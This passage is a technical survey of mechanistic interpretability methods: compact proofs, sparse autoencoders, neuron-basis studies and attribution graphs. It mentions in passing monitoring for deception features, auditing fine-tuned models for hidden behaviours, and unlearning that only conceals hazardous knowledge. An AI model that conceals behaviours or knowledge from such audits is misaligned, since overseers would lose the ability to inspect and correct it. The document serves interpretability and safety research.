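Causal scrubbing samples replacements at random, so its result is an average. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, ask for a guarantee. They use an explanation to write a program that reads a network's weights and computes a number *b*, and they prove that the program is valid for any weights of that architecture:

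$$\text{accuracy of the network} \;\geq\; b$$

They then judge the proof by how close *b* comes to the true accuracy (its tightness) and by its length, which they estimate from the number of arithmetic operations the program needs. Someone with no understanding of the network can produce a tight bound or a short proof, but not both. Running the network on every possible input gives the exact accuracy but a very long proof, and an empty proof shows only that accuracy is at least zero. Getting a tight bound from a short proof requires knowing something about how the network works. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) notes that the method can grade explanations from any source for accuracy and simplicity.

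Gross and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks differed only in their random seeds and were right 99.9% of the time on average. All of them attended more to larger numbers and copied what they attended to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplied the attention to it by about 3.4, so in the sequence 12, 50, 49, 3, a network attends to 50 about 3.4 times as much as to 49.

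The brute-force proof checks all 16.8 million sequences. A shorter proof uses the network's structure to show that only sequences with at most three distinct numbers need checking: the largest, the last, and one other. If the network succeeds on sequences made from 50, 3 and 12 and on those made from 50, 3 and 49, it must also succeed on the sequence above. The shorter proof cuts the work about four-million-fold and still guarantees an average accuracy of 95%.

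Even shorter proofs avoid checking every set of three numbers. They rely on the finding that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size, and assume that everything else in the calculation takes its worst possible value. The main version needed about a sixteenth of the work of the previous proof but guaranteed only 70% accuracy. Without one mathematical trick for handling the leftover variation, it guaranteed 35%. Among proofs of the same type, the bound tended to be tighter for networks whose attention depended more purely on size, which suggests that tightness reflects how faithful the explanation is.

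The researchers also estimated each proof's "unexplained dimensionality", the number of values someone would still have to measure to fully describe the network's behaviour if the proof's assumptions about its structure were true. It was about a billion for the brute-force proof, 16,000 for the 95% proof and 8,000 for the 70% proof. Of the measures described here, this one comes closest to counting what an explanation leaves out.

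The main obstacle to using such proofs on larger networks is accumulated error. Gross and colleagues simplified several matrices that the network multiplies together, and each simplification introduced a small error. In practice these errors did not build up, but the proof had to allow for the worst possible combination, so its estimate of the total error was orders of magnitude too large and the guarantee was useless. There may be no short explanation of why such errors don't add up, in which case even a correct explanation of a deep network could yield a useless guarantee. The researchers suggest arguing about typical cases rather than worst cases, which would give up the guarantee.

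### A circuit used on one input in a million

All these measures can give a nearly perfect score to an explanation that omits a rarely used mechanism. Suppose a circuit matters for one token in a million, and leaving it out raises the loss on that token by 10. The average loss then rises by 0.00001. With the figures from the first example, an otherwise perfect explanation would recover 99.9999% of the loss.

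In practice, the omission would probably not show up at all. The test in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* covers 128,000 tokens, and a sample of that size has an 88% chance of containing no token on which the circuit matters. In a model that processed a billion tokens a day for its users, the circuit would matter about a thousand times a day. It might only complete an obscure place name, or be the mechanism a safety researcher was hoping to find.

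Expressing the loss as pretraining compute doesn't help detect a rare mechanism, since a change of 0.00001 is too small to locate on a training curve. Causal scrubbing takes its replacement values mostly from inputs where the circuit is inactive, so replacing the circuit's activation matters only on the rare inputs that need it. A compact proof can also miss a rare mechanism, because a guarantee of 95% accuracy leaves room for wrong answers on nearly 790,000 of the 16.8 million sequences. To rule out such a mechanism, someone would have to specify a behavior and prove that the network doesn't show it on any input. Searching for the most damaging ablation, as Bushnaq and colleagues do, is better suited to finding rare failures than random sampling, but it doesn't check every input either.

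*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats coverage as a separate requirement from faithfulness and legibility and warns that a minimal explanation may leave out variables that matter on rare inputs. Researchers usually prefer the smallest circuit that performs the task, which makes such omissions more likely. The problem probably gets worse as models grow, because a large model may need only a small share of its circuits to predict common tokens well.

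Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that averages can conceal failures on particular prompts, but scores for single prompts can mislead too. Wu and colleagues compare two ways of averaging faithfulness, which they define as the circuit's result divided by the full model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 4 and 0.3. Adding up the results before dividing gives 4.3/4.1, an error of about 5%. Dividing first gives errors of 0% and 200%, for an average of 100%. That average is so high only because the model's logit difference on the second prompt is close to zero. Adding first can hide errors, because a circuit that overshoots on one prompt and undershoots by the same amount on another would get a perfect score.

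### Newer measures, and scores of zero

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms* (2026) also tested whether faithfulness scores pick out the better of two explanations. It compared pairs of equally large circuits by how well they reproduced the model's behaviour on new prompts, using a fixed method for replacing everything outside the circuit. The standard faithfulness score sometimes ranked the worse-performing circuit higher. The paper argues that this happens because circuit discovery rewards matching the model's outputs while much of the network is ablated, which isn't the same as finding what the intact network does. Passing the new test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a circuit is the mechanism.

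Researchers can also inflate a circuit's score by including more of the network in the test than the circuit they claim to have found. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that most studies keep every outgoing connection of the chosen components, including those the discovery method never identified. Keeping only the identified connections is a stricter test.

In November 2026, Barez and colleagues proposed a framework in which researchers report together whether importance scores match the effects of real interventions, how complete the explanation is, whether it stays stable across seeds and paraphrases, whether the parts it identifies are necessary and sufficient, and whether people can use it. To test the last of these, researchers would measure how much better people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs when they have the explanation, whereas none of the measures described earlier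 in this section involves a human reader.

The framework's completeness scores, however, still start from a chosen behaviour, so like targeted methods they miss whatever lies outside it. One of these scores, behavioural coverage, is the share of relevant prompts on which ablating the identified parts changes the result by more than some threshold, so an entire layer could score close to 100%.

Leo Gao argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that imperfect measures aren't what holds the field back. Gao favours tests like the ones above, such as replacing activations with predictions from written explanations, and causal scrubbing or a successor to it. But Gao says the strongest measures researchers can devise give all existing techniques a score of "precisely zero", so researchers have to use weaker ones to see any progress. Gao doesn't name these measures. The causal scrubbing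 scores of 72% and 86% each concerned a single behaviour in a very small network, so they don't contradict Gao's claim if it refers to explanations of whole models.

Gao takes the zeros as a sign that there is plenty of room to improve before anyone needs a watertight definition of full understanding. The zeros also create an incentive problem, because a researcher who adopts a stricter test may get results that look no better than older ones. A researcher who helped develop causal scrubbing gave a similar reason for its limited use, saying that it is somewhat annoying to implement and makes people's explanations look bad.

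## Listing everything a network represents

A complete explanation needs a list of what the network represents, including whatever nobody thought to look for. Since about 2023 researchers have mostly tried to produce that list with sparse autoencoders. In late 2026 a group at the AI startup Goodfire argued for the simpler approach of reading the network's own neurons.

### A dictionary learned without labels

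Researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations saved from the network they want to explain. Take the activation vector *h* at one layer for one token. The encoder turns it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

The decoder then tries to rebuild *h* from that list:

$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

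Each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed direction in the space of activations, and together these directions form the dictionary. The number *f<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of entry *i* in this particular activation. Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder together to lower a loss, averaged over a very large number of tokens:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes every active entry, so the total is usually lowest when only a few entries are used to rebuild an activation. The directions must keep a length of 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the *f*'s and lengthening the *d*'s. The constant λ sets how much accuracy to give up for sparsity. Gao and colleagues, at OpenAI, removed the penalty and kept only the *k* largest entries for each token.

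The method assumes superposition, meaning that the network stores many features as overlapping directions and only a few are active at a time. If so, a set of directions that can rebuild most activations, using as few directions as possible for each, is a good guess at the features. The idea came from neuroscience, where Olshausen and Field showed in the 1990s that sparse coding could explain how certain cells in the visual cortex respond.

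An SAE's loss doesn't refer to any concept, so training needs only activations from ordinary text, whereas a probe for deception needs labelled examples before training starts. People label the SAE's entries afterwards by looking at the passages where each entry is most active and working out what those passages have in common. Training produces an entry for any pattern that recurs often enough to lower the loss, so an SAE can find features that nobody was looking for or has a word for. But it can miss very rare patterns, because an entry for one barely lowers the average loss.

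### What the large dictionaries left out

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained dictionaries of roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million entries on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model. Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but even the largest dictionary had entries for only about 60% of them.

The researchers also looked for entries for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. Whether a concept had an entry depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training data, and larger dictionaries included rarer concepts. About 65% of the entries in the largest dictionary were never active in the researchers' sample, which left around 12 million working entries. A concept had an even chance of having an entry when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of working entries. By this rule,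 finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with about a billion working entries.

Unusually, this check measures coverage without using the language model's loss. It can show that a list is incomplete, but because someone has to write down the boroughs first, it can't count missing entries that nobody could have named.

The gaps were larger when measured by loss than the example of the boroughs suggests. Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary recovered only about 10% of pretraining compute, even though it had 16 million entries and was trained on activations from 40 billion tokens. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time usually left a language model performing like one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. That damage came from a single SAE at one layer.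 Following features from layer to layer requires inserting SAEs at several layers at once, which could reduce performance further.

One explanation for the shortfall is that the dictionaries were too small. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found reasons to doubt that this fully explains it. "Dark matter" is their name for the error that remains after reconstruction, *h* − *ĥ*. If this error came only from rare features missing from the dictionary, a larger dictionary should do well on some tokens that a smaller one reconstructed poorly. Instead, larger dictionaries mostly did poorly on the same tokens as smaller ones.

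The researchers could also predict about half of the error vector, and over 90% of the variation in its size, by applying a fixed linear map to the original activation. Compared with that half, the other half seemed to contain fewer features that a dictionary had yet to learn, and new SAEs did worse when trained on it. It still accounted for its proportional share of the damage to the language model's predictions. SAEs are built on the assumption that an activation is a sum of a few directions. Some of what a network represents may not take that form, and if so, adding entries to the dictionary would not capture it.

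### Splitting and absorption

The entries that a dictionary does contain can also mislead, because the sparsity charge affects which features they represent.

A larger dictionary can split one feature into several, which is called feature splitting. When Anthropic's researchers studied a one-layer language model in 2023, a small dictionary had a single feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three, which responded to letters in such strings, to digits, and to strings that encoded ordinary text. The researchers had not known that the model made the last distinction. But feature splitting also means that the number of features found depends on the dictionary size the researchers choose, and no size has turned out to be the canonical one.

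Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1 when the token is "short". An SAE with one entry for each direction reconstructs the activation perfectly, with a penalty of 2λ. If the "short" entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can reconstruct the same activation alone, with a value of √2 and a penalty of about 1.41λ. Training therefore favours the tilted entry, and the "starts with S" entry stays at zero on "short", even though the word starts with S.

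*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found this with first letters in real language models. Entries that seemed to detect a letter reliably failed on particular words for no visible reason. The arithmetic applies to any general concept that always accompanies a more specific one. An entry for lying, for example, could fail to activate on one common kind of lie because that kind had its own entry. Someone who monitored only the general entry would miss those lies, even though the dictionary, judged by its loss, had represented everything correctly.

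Researchers still train and publish dictionaries for new models. Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing model internals, lists SAEs for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. The site also lists Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, which includes transcoders that imitate a layer's computation rather than rewriting its activations. Alibaba has released a set of dictionaries for its own Qwen models, and David Chanin has trained several of the others.

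Complaints about SAEs also continue. In its annotated rap verses, *Methodological disaster zone* first insults SAEs by calling their training more art than science. Another line alludes to their results on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting and steering concepts, where they did worse than even simple baselines. A dictionary is still a good way to find unexpected things in a model, but there is no reliable estimate of how much it misses.

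### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers need a dictionary because the neurons themselves aren't readable. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* gives the usual view, that most neurons in ordinary networks seem to perform many distinct functions. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemanticity, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. If a network with two neurons stores only two features, each at 45 degrees to both neurons, then each neuron responds to both features, even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. A neuron can also seem polysemantic because it tracks one thing that the observer has no concept for. A commenter on that post imagined a neuron that tracks entropy. An observer who lacks that concept sees the neuron's activation also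 rise when two separate gases mix, and concludes that the neuron must be polysemantic.

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had made roughly this kind of mistake. Before joining Goodfire, Cammarata helped develop methods for studying single neurons at OpenAI, and much of the essay reinterprets examples from that work, which come from an early image-recognition network called InceptionV1. The network's most famous neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it responded to a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of an interview in MIT Technology Review.

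Another standard example was a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons. They interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons from which later layers could recover it. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the same structure.

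The last layer of InceptionV1 had almost no easily interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames flaws in the architecture, and retrained the network with later improvements while keeping its size and training data the same. After that, 99–100% of the neurons in the layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The small versions had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general where a large version had many for particular kinds of car. Superposition would predict instead that a network short of neurons packs unrelated things together.

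For language models, the essay's main figures come from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. They count poles rather than neurons, because neurons in most recent language models have two inputs instead of one. The activation of such a neuron is

$$a = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h) \times (u\cdot h)$$

where *g* and *u* are two lists of weights and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. The neuron then adds *a* times a fixed output vector *w* to the residual stream. The first factor acts as a gate. If *g·h* is 4 and *u·h* is −3, the activation is about −11.8, and the neuron adds a large amount of −*w*. If *g·h* is −4 instead, the gate is nearly closed and the activation is only about 0.2. A neuron's strong positive and strong negative activations are its two poles, and they can respond to quite different texts.

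Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Earlier results were far worse. Anthropic's 2023 study of the one-layer model scored how well people could interpret each neuron on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models, tools and criteria have all changed since then, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

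Cammarata attributes most of the remaining apparent muddle to the way neurons grow during training, which the essay calls recursive generalization. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the finished neuron would find "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated. Other muddles come from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to do several unrelated things because the tool looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata later noticed that the neuron was often predicting that "boat" came next.

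These explanations are plausible, but each links the neuron's functions after the fact, and people are good at finding links. If the famous neuron had responded to cats and bicycles, someone could probably have suggested a shape they share. The explanation for "iy" is stronger because it describes intermediate stages that anyone can look for in copies of the model saved earlier in training.

### Goodfire's measurements

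A more systematic follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, November 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, set out three ways in which neurons could have failed as units. Single neurons might rarely play an identifiable role. Each might be strongly active on texts too varied to describe briefly. Or descriptions might be too imprecise to predict when a neuron is active and how strongly. The researchers tested these possibilities on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many separate MLPs (the experts) and a router sends each token to a few of them.

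They first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each token to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. Most of a neuron's effect came from activations above its 97th percentile or below its 3rd.

A 2.9% rise is small but not negligible. In the four-layer model whose training curve Bushnaq and colleagues used, it would raise the loss from 2.71 to about 2.79. That model's loss had fallen below 2.79 somewhere between 27% and 82% of the way through its training compute. Qwen's curve will differ, but the comparison shows why a perfect account of the strong activations could still fall well short of explaining the whole model.

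To find out what neurons do, the researchers traced which upstream neurons activated each one and which downstream neurons used its output, then grouped similar cases into modes. The older practice was to read only the texts that activate a neuron. Two very different texts can belong to one mode if the neuron plays the same role in both. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were polysemantic.

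AI agents then experimented on each neuron and wrote a description, which the researchers tested in several ways. Using only the description, a judge model could distinguish passages where the neuron was active from random texts with 95% accuracy. Random texts are easy to rule out, though, and even with 95% accuracy, most of the passages the judge picks could be wrong. If a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000 and the judge is wrong 5% of the time in either direction, then out of 100,000 passages it would pick 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active and 4,995 where it isn't.

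The second test is close to the strict one that researchers had proposed for SAE features. A model predicted the neuron's activation on each token from the neuron's description. The researchers then replaced the real activations with these predictions and measured how much of the damage from ablating the neuron this undid. Where the neuron was strongly active, the predictions undid 73% of the damage that the researchers judged restorable. This score is more informative than the 95% because it would penalise a description that was too broad. But it covers the replacement of only one neuron. If descriptions replaced all the neurons together, errors in early layers would change the inputs to later ones, and the 73% doesn't measure how much damage that would do.

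Agents also used the descriptions to write new texts, and some of these activated neurons more strongly than any text in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. This would be unlikely if the descriptions only summarised each neuron's top examples.

Arora, Wu and colleagues returned to neurons before Goodfire did. In January 2026 they reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as SAE features, and they used the neurons to trace circuits without training a second network.

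### What a neuron adds to the stream

Two weeks after Goodfire's paper, a member of Anthropic's fellowship programme and an Anthropic researcher published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which examines what each neuron contributes as well as what activates it. The contribution is easier to study than it sounds, because a neuron always adds some multiple of the same vector *w*. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both in a question about a password-cracking tool and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, but it adds "John" in both cases, since the tool is called John the Ripper.

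To translate output vectors into words, Shone and Dunlap used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian records how sensitive each output is to a small change in each input. The J-lens averages Jacobians over many positions in many texts to produce one linear map for each layer, which turns an activation into the concepts it represents. The readings are imperfect. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions contribute very noisy sensitivities, which corrupt the average, and offer an improved version that discards most of them.

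Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This weakens the idea that a neuron's output is usually a mixture that later layers have to separate. It does not confirm Cammarata's 90%, because it counts cases rather than neurons. A neuron that helped with cooking in one case and tax law in another would pass their test every time, as long as it never added both at once.

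They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them. If this holds up, researchers may be able to describe the whole model in a single vocabulary rather than making a new list for each layer. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, though those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

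A list of neurons can evidently be useful well before it is complete. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) picked neurons for practical tasks by their descriptions and J-lens readings, without training anything. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adding the neurons' output vectors to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. Comparing the neurons of a fine-tuned model with those of the original helped an auditor find behaviours that the fine-tuning had hidden. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

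### How many jobs is one job?

Cammarata concedes that the 90% depends on the auditor's criteria, and wanted to leave it out until early readers asked for a number. How strong an activation must be to count makes a large difference. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and people around him, and the Titanic neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counts those weak activations will conclude that each neuron represents more things, although Cammarata thinks they will mostly be related. In small samples restricted to strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

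Whether to count two related idioms in different languages as one thing or two is also a choice. So is counting by pole, since a neuron with unrelated functions at its two ends counts as two clean poles. The essay argues that the exact score matters much less than why things share a neuron. That is a fair point about superposition, but a safety researcher who wants a full inventory can't ignore the 2–4% of poles that nobody understands. Qwen3-32B has well over a million neurons, so that share comes to at least tens of thousands of poles.

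Researchers disagree about what individual neurons represent. *NeuronScope* (2026), written months before the essay, treats many neurons as responding to several unrelated patterns and attributes vague descriptions to the practice of assigning each neuron only one. It uses agents to refine descriptions against activation data, a method similar to Goodfire's. Some of the disagreement may therefore be about what to call the same observations.

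*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) challenges the sparsity result more specifically. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep on every token for its loss to rise by no more than Goodfire's 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number to interpret for a single token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The number also rose in the other three families of ordinary models, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

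Goodfire's choice of model probably improved its results. Its 92.2% figure left out the shared expert, an extra MLP that runs on every token. inneratom-ai calculates that Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, rather than 7.8%, when that expert is counted. A better rule, which ranks all the neurons together, needs 12%. Neurons in mixture-of-experts models may also be less polysemantic to begin with. *The Expert Strikes Back* reports that they are consistently less polysemantic than neurons in ordinary models, and that the gap widens as the router uses a smaller share of the experts, but Cammarata found the two kinds of model roughly similar.

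The router could produce some of this effect by itself. If it sends an expert only tokens of a certain kind, the expert's neurons will look selective whatever they do. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. Nobody has yet run the same check on Goodfire's model. The result may not carry over, because the choice of expert in that model depends much less on which token is being processed.

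The choice of texts matters as well as the model. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) observes that people wanted interpretability to anticipate what models do in unfamiliar situations, and that results on familiar text are little help with that. The post suggests testing neurons on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself, on gibberish, on the odd tokens that make models malfunction, and on attempts to get round their safety training. It also proposes that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Goodfire's artificially strong examples show that its descriptions hold beyond the corpus in one respect, but they push a neuron further in a direction that the agents already know about, so they don't reveal a second function that appears only in jailbreaks.

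Chris Potts of Stanford University was blunter in the press, calling Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that made the underlying problems no easier, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, took a particular interest in Cammarata's work. With money at stake, the Anthropic study is more valuable because it comes from another company and used an ordinary model. It did not repeat the audit behind the 90%, but a labelling study that inneratom-ai has announced would do so.

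Even if the neurons turn out to be interpretable, superposition may remain elsewhere in the network. The largest Gemma 3 model has about 1.3 million neurons, and each adds its vector to a residual stream with only a few thousand dimensions. That space can hold at most a few thousand mutually perpendicular directions, so the neurons' outputs have to overlap. A layer that reads the stream receives their sum. Many SAEs, including those for Claude 3 Sonnet, are designed to decompose this sum, and a list of interpretable neurons does not remove the need to do so.

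### The same names for different computations

Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote in response to the essay that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. This needn't contradict the 90% figure, because knowing what a neuron responds to is only a small part of knowing how a network works.

The network that computes absolute values makes the difference plain. One of its neurons is active when *x* is positive, the other when *x* is negative, and those labels are exactly right. With output weights of 1 and 1, the network computes |*x*|. Change the second output weight to −1 and the result is

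$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) = x$$

so the network now copies its input. For −3, the first network gives 3 and the second gives −3. The neurons respond to the same inputs as before, and a list of what activates them would be identical for both networks.

Reading the outputs too, as Shone and Dunlap do, would reveal the changed sign, which is enough when there are only two neurons. But in the largest Gemma 3 model, explaining one token would mean combining about 286,000 contributions, many of which matter only because of what others have already added. Facts that depend on many neurons at once pose the same problem on a smaller scale. Each neuron may represent something relevant, such as a country or the idea of a capital city, without any of them containing the step that picks the right capital.

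A list may omit some of the units that a network uses. Suppose a model represents animals through attributes, with neurons for "large", "grey" and "has a trunk", and a later layer has a mechanism that responds only to elephants. The mechanism reads a particular weighted combination of the three neurons, and no entry in the list corresponds to that combination, even though the three labels describe every elephant correctly. Adding an entry for "elephant" would help a reader recognise the mechanism, but the list would then contain the same information twice. The same choice arises with SAEs. A dictionary of attributes and a dictionary of animals could both reconstruct the activations well, so reconstruction error alone would not show which one the later layers use.

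Describing neurons also leaves out attention heads, which have none. A perfect description of every neuron in GPT-2 small might explain the MLP layers that the account of the Mary-and-John task did not, but it would omit the 26 heads that move the name to where the model uses it.

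## From single-input circuits to a map of the whole

To learn how features connect, researchers have to trace their effects through the MLP layers, which is hard to do with sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so its effect on a later feature depends on what else is active. In 2024, two groups addressed this by replacing the MLPs with something easier to trace: Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, and Ge, Zhu and colleagues, in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*.

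### Replacing the MLPs

A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary. Its only nonlinear step determines whether each feature is active. When the transcoder replaces the MLP, the direct effect of one feature on a later one is therefore the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight.

Anthropic's version of this approach, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe in *Circuit Tracing*, uses a cross-layer transcoder, or CLT. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

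$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell), \qquad \hat y^\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k\to\ell}\, a^k$$

Here *x<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the residual stream entering the MLP at layer ℓ, *a<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the vector of feature activations at that layer, and *ŷ<sup>ℓ</sup>* is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets every number below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. As with an SAE, training balances prediction error against a penalty for active features.

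Circuits are shorter with a CLT because each of its features can write to many layers. Models often strengthen the same feature over several layers, and a CLT can represent this with one feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step chain of Copenhagen features, which the CLT reduced to features in layer 1.

The researchers trained CLTs with up to 10 million features for a small 18-layer model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. Replacing all of a model's MLPs with a CLT gives a "replacement model", which keeps the original attention layers. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test included only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text was probably higher. Still, a replacement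 that differs this often is an unreliable guide to the original, and the researchers mostly study a corrected version that they build separately for each prompt.

### Building a graph for one prompt

They first run the original model on the prompt and record where each attention head attends and the numbers by which the model rescales its vectors between steps. They hold both fixed. Then, at each layer and token, they subtract the CLT's prediction from the MLP's real output and add the difference back as an error term. The corrected model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this isn't evidence that the features are right, because the error terms would make up the difference however poor the CLT was.

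With attention and rescaling fixed, features affect one another linearly, and the influence of a source feature *s* on a target *t* is

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t}$$

where *a<sub>s</sub>* is the source's activation and *w* adds up every route from *s* to *t*, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, the edge between them is 1.2. The edges into a feature add up to its total input, before the threshold. An attribution graph is the map of all these edges. Its nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the error terms and the likeliest output tokens.

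Even a short prompt can give millions of edges, so the researchers prune. They ignore the signs of the edges, scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1, and put the results in a matrix *A*. The matrix

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

then gives the influence of each node on every other along paths of any length. If "Dallas" supplies 0.8 of the input to "Texas", and "Texas" supplies half the input to "say Austin", that path counts for 0.4. By default the researchers keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. The result can still have hundreds of nodes, so they group features with similar roles by hand into "supernodes".

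### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Haiku completes with "Austin". It might have memorised the answer or worked out the state first.

In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which favours the names of capital cities. Both groups activate "say Austin" features, which raise the score of the output token. The researchers concluded that Haiku reasons in two steps here, although a shortcut also operates.

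They then intervened in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", Haiku gave answers that were not capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

The swap is the most convincing of these tests, because the graph predicted a particular new answer and Haiku gave it. The effects on neighbouring features are weaker evidence. Ameisen and colleagues explain that, with attention held fixed, changing a feature will almost certainly change the features it feeds directly, so only the effects further along, including the final output, can prove a graph wrong. The researchers also often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change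 the output, because setting them to zero was not enough. They suspect that their features capture only part of each mechanism.

### How much the graphs miss

According to Neuronpedia, other groups have since rebuilt the method for open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B and reproduced many of the findings. But Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they describe only a small fraction of what Haiku was doing.

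One reason is that error terms feed other nodes, but nothing in the graph accounts for them. Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much error terms matter. Completeness is the share of the input to important nodes that comes from features and tokens. The replacement score, which is stricter, is the share of the influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. On a line about telephoning patent examiners, the 18-layer model's graph scored 0.80 for completeness but 0.61 for replacement, so 39% of the influence started in error terms.

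Pruning lowers these figures further. A graph explaining how the model completed an acronym had a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the default 55. Graphs for unusual prompts can be much worse. When someone asked Haiku for malware in scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, and the researchers couldn't trace what made it refuse. Safety researchers would particularly want to understand prompts like this.

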